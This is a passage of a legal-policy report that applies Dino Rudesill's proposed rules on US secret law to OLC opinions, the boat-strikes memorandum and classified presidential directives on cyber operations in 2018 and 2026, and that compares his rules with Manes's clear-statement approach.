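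Rudesill describes the bill as requiring publication of all future OLC opinions, but it seems to exempt classified material. EPIC's *Senators Duckworth and Leahy Re-Introduce DOJ OLC Transparency Act* (2022) notes this exception, as does the *Statement on Senate Judiciary Subcmte Hearing* from Demand Progress, an advocacy group that supported the bill. The exception is a large one, because the memoranda after September 11 were highly classified, and so is the one on the boat strikes. The bill would probably not have let the public read any of them. It would have helped Congress, which according to EPIC would receive unredacted copies. The FISC rule that Rudesill puts second in his sequence would do more for the public, because it requires at least a summary even when the opinion is classified.

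The appropriations committees of both chambers have taken a milder approach in recent years, including language on disclosing OLC opinions in the documents that accompany their bills. Perlin testified that as of April 2026, OLC had not begun to publish proactively. She asked for stronger language, including a public list of every opinion still in effect. That list would answer Rudesill's complaint that nobody outside the executive branch knows how much of this law there is. But agencies follow committee language out of respect, not because it binds them, as Robert Litt pointed out about the intelligence annexes, and respect apparently hasn't been enough to get OLC to publish proactively.

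### The boat strikes as a test

The strikes began about eight months after Rudesill's essay appeared. Much of what the public knows about OLC's memorandum comes from anonymous sources. They told CNN that it equates drug cartels with terrorists and emphasizes the deaths that drugs cause in the United States. T. Elliot Gaiser, the head of OLC, drew on the memorandum when he told selected lawmakers that the strikes did not count as "hostilities" under the law that limits a president's use of force without Congress.

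By early October 2025, lawmakers had repeatedly asked for the opinion without success, according to a CNN report that KION carried. The administration let members and their staffs read it in mid-November, and one senator, quoted by the ACLU, found it "broad enough to authorize just about anything". But at a hearing in July 2026, a senior Democratic senator complained that the Justice Department had refused to release the opinion even in a classified setting. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche answered that Gaiser had been available to explain it, which he called "extraordinarily transparent". The ACLU recounts this exchange in a letter to the court (2026). Perhaps the senator wanted a copy rather than a chance to read one, or perhaps access was uneven. Either way, the administration decided who saw the opinion and when.

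The public has seen none of the memorandum. In a letter of November 24, lawmakers asked for a redacted version and noted that the Justice Department had released its opinions on the strikes in Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 (U.S. Senate, 2025). In March 2026 OLC gave the ACLU part of another document but withheld the memorandum in full. Kalmbacher (2026), in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*, reported that the two sides were still arguing over the presidential privilege on November 20. By then the strikes had killed about 234 people.

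This is close to what Rudesill feared, since an administration acted on a sweeping legal claim before Congress could read the argument for it. The case is milder than the one after September 11, because the public learned of the opinion within weeks and already knew roughly what the administration was claiming. On October 2, 2025, the administration had notified Congress that it regarded members of certain cartels as "unlawful combatants" whom the president could order the military to kill. Critics could respond to that claim, and even Yoo argued in the Washington Post that a military campaign against the drug trade would be unconstitutional. But they couldn't answer OLC's reasoning or see what limits, if any, it set.

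In a published opinion in April 2026, OLC declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. That 1978 law makes White House records public property. In May a federal judge, John Bates, ordered most White House employees to keep preserving their records, CBS News reported. By contrast, the parties in the suit over the boat-strikes memorandum have spent nearly a year litigating whether the public may read it.

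The comparison supports Rudesill's claim that publication lets the other branches correct the executive, but it makes the claim look slightly stronger than it is. Judges are much more reluctant to rule on military force than on record-keeping, so publishing the boat-strikes memorandum might bring only sharper criticism. The records opinion also shows that publication doesn't stop OLC from making aggressive claims, though it does give opponents something definite to challenge in court.

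## What rules does he propose, and how would they apply to cyber operations?

Rudesill's plan begins with publishing the Justice Department's opinions. He also wants common rules for secret law in all three branches, though he doesn't assume the country will adopt them. In the second part of his 2016 Just Security essay, he sets out three options: keep the status quo, abolish secret law, or reform it.

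He weighs these against five constitutional values. The rule of law, the public's right to choose its laws and officials, and people's ability to adjust their conduct to the law usually count against secret law. Protecting classified facts and leaving room for candid deliberation usually count in its favor.

### Three options

The best argument for the status quo is that agencies will run secret programs anyway, and a secret rule can control such a program in detail. If every rule had to be public, lawmakers would have to write about hidden surveillance in general terms, and the rules would mean less to the people doing it. A second possible defense, that the public already gets enough warning through reports between the branches, inspectors general, whistleblowers, the press and leaks, is much less convincing. According to Manes, the surveillance court began issuing its secret interpretations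 on phone records in 2006, so the public waited seven years for a warning and got it only because a contractor broke the secrecy rules. Rudesill notes that depending on such breaches damages the system's legitimacy.

Those who would abolish secret law can argue that the Constitution's lawmaking process depends on publicity. A bill passes through several stages and institutions, where people can see a bad idea and improve or reject it. A secret authority skips much of this process, so weak reasoning survives, as it did in the interrogation memoranda. But if secret law were abolished, secret programs might continue without the rules that govern them. Until the 1970s Congress controlled such programs through vague statutes and sealed letters, and few people would want to go back to that.

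The case for reform is that the public can keep a good deal of control over a law it can't read if it knows that the law exists, who made it and when it expires. Rudesill recommends his rules only "if the republic decides it will tolerate some secret law", but his 2017 and 2025 essays both build on them.

### Five rules

Rudesill's cardinal rule is public law supremacy. Secret law must stay within public statutes, and those who write it must defer very strongly to the public's understanding of those statutes. He argues that secret law may therefore limit the government's power but not enlarge it. Under this rule, a classified annex could forbid the National Security Agency to use a technique that a statute allows, but a secret opinion could not authorize bulk collection under a statute that seems to require some link to a suspect.

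His Anti-Kafka rule forbids secret criminal law, because people cannot knowingly obey a prohibition they have never seen. It also bars the government from using secret law to impose any other duty on the public. Rudesill's example is the national security letter, a demand for records that can come with a gag order forbidding the recipient to discuss it. These gag orders are controversial even though a public statute authorizes them. He thinks a gag order based on secret law would be unacceptable, because citizens must always be able to change the law that affects them.

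Under the shallow secrecy rule, the government has to tell the public whenever it makes a secret law. Congress and the surveillance court already provide such "bell ringers" in some form, so the rule would mostly change the executive branch. It would have to publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, each time it created an unpublished legal authority. Rudesill's model notice has eight fields:

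- issuing entity
- index number
- subject
- entities concerned
- date of the notice
- effective date
- expiration date
- declassification or publication date

Rudesill's sample notice announces an OLC authority on surveillance that concerns the FBI and the National Security Agency. The authority takes effect ten days after the notice, and four years later it expires and becomes public on the same day. Rudesill also wants officials to feel obliged to explain the legal basis of secret activities as fully as they can without exposing sensitive facts.

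In June 2017, Rudesill proposed a Secret Law Management Act under which all current and future secret law, in every branch, would expire fairly quickly. He suggested two years, to match a Congress, or four, to match a president's term. The expiration date is meant to keep secret law from continuing through inertia. Officials who wanted to keep a secret law they inherited would have to review it, formally approve it again and publish a new notice. For Congress, the expiration would cover both the classified addenda and the statutory references that give them force. He also wanted the public to learn how many pages and provisions the addenda contain and how long the provisions last, since none of this would compromise a secret program.

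The fifth rule calls for several stages of review inside each branch and for Congress to see all secret law. Rudesill would support it with a "secret law legal corps", a nonpartisan group of career lawyers in all three branches with clearance to read everything. Without that access, a lawyer drafting a classified annex for Congress may not know that a classified presidential directive already covers the same subject.

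### Who would apply them?

The supremacy rule would have barred the secret reading of Section 215, if anyone had enforced it. But Rudesill relies on the officials who write secret law to work out what the public takes a statute to mean, and they often have the strongest reason to get this wrong. Many statutes also have no public understanding. Few voters are likely to have had a view on the word "relevant" in Section 215 before 2013, and a determined lawyer could argue that Congress chose a broad word, so the public should have expected a broad law. The rule is clearest for something like torture and gives much less guidance on technical questions. Rudesill doesn't assign any members of the legal corps to argue for the ordinary reading, though that might help.

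Bell ringers have a similar weakness, because the executive branch would write the notices about itself. If an agency skipped one, outsiders probably wouldn't find out, because they would be relying on the notice to tell them. Index numbers help slightly, since a reader who saw numbers 1 and 3 would ask about number 2, but an agency bent on hiding an opinion wouldn't number it. In the essays where he sets out the rules, Rudesill attaches no penalty to a missing notice. Congress could add one by making any unannounced authority void. Officials who relied on it would then lose its legal protection, which would give them a selfish reason to check for the notice before acting.

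An agency also has to know which documents need a notice. The court in the boat-strikes case judged OLC's memorandum by how the Defense Department had treated it. That evidence does not yet exist when officials create the authority, which is when Rudesill wants the notice given. Agencies can apply his own test, whether the wording binds anyone, as soon as a document is written, but it gives drafters a reason to call an order "guidance".

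In his 2025 Just Security essay, Rudesill writes of an "ocean of agency-level memos and directives". Requiring a notice for every one would make the important ones hard to find. It is probably better to start with only presidential directives and OLC opinions, even though agencies could then put their secret rules in other documents, because Congress could at least check whether agencies were complying.

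Rudesill doesn't discuss one problem with the sunset. If secret law may only limit the government, then the government becomes freer whenever a secret law lapses. For example, if nobody renews an annex that forbids a surveillance technique, the agency may use the technique again, and the public won't know. Publishing such rules by default would be safer than letting them expire. In his April 2016 brief, Rudesill wrote that secret laws should "automatically expire or be declassified", but his 2017 proposal is for expiry.

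### Courts, and doubts about the label

Manes would give judges a larger role. Under a clear statement rule, a court refuses to read a law as permitting something unless the legislature has plainly said so. Manes argues that the Constitution's text and structure justify such a rule against secret law. An administration that wanted to keep a binding rule hidden could not rely on vague statutory language and would have to ask Congress for permission in public. He also proposes a statute with public rules that courts would enforce.

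This is a better answer to the enforcement problem than Rudesill's because the judges are outside the executive branch. But a court can't act until someone sues, and no one can sue over a secret rule without suspecting that it exists. Plaintiffs could learn that from Rudesill's notices, so the two proposals would work better together.

Manes also judges secret laws by degree. He asks how much a law affects people outside the government, how novel and unforeseeable it is, how much detail officials disclose, how long the secrecy will last and how deep it is. These criteria cover some cases that the Anti-Kafka rule seems to miss. For example, the government kept secret the basic rules for putting people on the No-Fly List, which bars them from flying in US airspace. Those rules didn't create a crime or order travelers to do anything, so they arguably satisfied the Anti-Kafka rule as Rudesill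 words it. They do badly under Manes's criteria because they affect travelers so severely.

Manes credits Elizabeth Goitein's 2016 Brennan Center report, *The New Era of Secret Law*, with the most comprehensive compilation of secret Justice Department opinions that govern the executive branch. Routine notices would let anyone keep such a list up to date without depending on an advocacy group to compile it.

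A more basic objection is that "secret law" is the wrong name. Donesa (2014), in *Is Secret Law Really Either?*, points out that "portions of all three branches" knew about the phone-records program and ratified it in a manner consistent with their powers. That is a fair correction to the idea of a rogue agency, but it does little to weaken Rudesill's argument, because he defines secret law by whether the government published it, not by whether any official outside the agency had read it. And if only a portion of Congress knew how the executive branch and the court read Section 215, other members couldn't know what they were voting to renew.

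### The 2018 order on cyberattacks

Cyber operations are a good test of these rules because presidents have governed them largely through classified directives. Until August 2018 the main one was Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20). According to Defense One's *Are there new rules for cyberwar?* (2018), it required the president's approval for cyber actions with "significant consequences" and set strict conditions for emergency operations by the secretary of defense. It also required several agencies, including the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security, to vet proposals. Critics complained that the vetting delayed operations, as CyberScoop reported, while supporters valued it as a way to think through an attack's repercussions.

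Trump replaced PPD-20 with another classified order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. According to a news report carried by Pulse Nigeria, the order appeared to let Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, act with minimal consultation with other agencies. John Bolton, then the national security adviser, told reporters that "our hands are not as tied" as under Obama, but the administration had not publicly described the order.

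Outsiders therefore argued about a text they couldn't see. The law professor Bobby Chesney inferred that there would be less vetting between agencies. *What Do the Trump Administration’s Changes to PPD-20 Mean*, a guest post for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested that fears of escalation might be overblown. The public didn't know who had to approve Cyber Command's operations, but it did know the command's strategy. That spring the command's head, Paul Nakasone, had released a document calling for continuous engagement with adversaries, as the Hoover Institution's *The Domestic Legal Framework* recounts.

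Rudesill wrote about cyber operations in "Trump's Secret Order on Pulling the Cyber Trigger", which Lawfare published on August 29, 2018, according to his curriculum vitae at the Mershon Center, and in a 2020 book chapter, *Cyber Operations, Legal Secrecy, and Civil-Military Relations*. In the chapter, he argues that Congress and the president have grown too comfortable delegating broad authority to commanders, some of it through secret law. He adds that civilian officials are often the least familiar with cyber weapons, and that operations that skip careful interagency planning and presidential review raise the risks and weaken civilian control. He wants Congress to use its constitutional power over the armed forces to write better decision procedures and make the law more transparent.

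A bell-ringer notice in 2018 would have helped only a little. The public would have learned that the president had issued a directive on cyber operations, which agencies it concerned and when it would expire, but not that it was looser than the order it replaced. The model notice has no field for the authority being replaced, though one could easily be added. The sunset rule would have helped more, because the next administration would have had to formally approve the order by 2022 or let it lapse.

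### The 2026 memorandum on private hacking

On August 12, 2026, Trump signed another directive on cyber operations, and this time the administration published most of it. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) creates a program in which vetted American companies, under federal control, may break into the computers of foreign criminal groups to spy on them or to disrupt or destroy their systems. Two executive directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone or to amount to a use of force under international law.

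The administration justifies the program by the scale of the crime it targets. Americans reported losing more than $20.8 billion to such crime in 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). A classified annex to the memorandum governs how the program coordinates operations with other agencies and how officials ensure that it attacks only the right groups. The verdicts below are this report's, reached by applying Rudesill's rules to the memorandum's public text.

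The memorandum does well on public law supremacy, at least on its face. Trump ordered the program to comply with the Constitution and federal law, including the main anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The new power for companies is in the public text, and the annex, as described there, mainly restrains them. But targeting rules can also loosen restrictions. Under the memorandum, officials assume that a group does not belong to a foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows that it does. A great deal could therefore depend on how the annex treats that evidence, which nobody can judge from the public text.

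The administration has also disclosed less about its legal theory than about the program. Cooper and Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, infer that it is relying on an exemption in the anti-hacking statute for the lawful activities "of a law enforcement agency". No court has squarely decided whether the exemption protects a private company acting for such an agency. An ordinary reader might well think it does not, and Rudesill's rule would resolve that kind of doubt against the government. He also expects officials to explain their reading of the law, which neither the memorandum nor the accompanying fact sheet does.

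The memorandum appears to meet the Anti-Kafka rule, because it creates no crime and its duties fall on companies that volunteer and sign a contract. But Cooper and Chertoff warn that a company that exceeds its authorization could face substantial liability. If the classified annex helps set the limits of an authorization, secret law will help determine where lawful hacking ends and a crime begins. The company should at least know its own limits, because it must receive written approval and direction, but someone whose computer it damages by mistake may have no way to find out whether it exceeded them.

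The memorandum does best on shallow secrecy. Anyone can learn that the annex exists, who issued it, which agencies it concerns and roughly what it covers. The public text describes the annex's subject in more detail than Rudesill's one-word subject line, but it lacks an index number and a date for declassifying the annex. The operating procedures, which the executive directors had until October 11 to write, may also stay secret, because the memorandum doesn't require anyone to publish them. They are binding, since the directors may not approve any operation that violates them. Soon after the signing, CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* criticized the memorandum for lacking details that would "make or break the effort".

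The memorandum fails the rule against inertia because neither it nor the annex has a public expiration date. Officials must evaluate each company at least once a year and keep improving the procedures, but future presidents don't have to reapprove the annex.

Rudesill's rule calls for review of the law itself, but the memorandum mostly provides for review of operations. The directors have to coordinate with each other and write the procedures with the Homeland Security Council, and the Justice Department reviews activity aimed at Americans. Cooper and Chertoff note that the consultation between agencies resembles the process Trump abolished along with PPD-20. The public text doesn't show how many lawyers examined the annex, or whether any of them could see the other secret law on cyber operations. It also doesn't mention Congress. The directors' annual report goes to two White House officials,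 the homeland security adviser and the national cyber director. Members of Congress may have seen the annex under some other arrangement, but the memorandum gives them no right to see it.
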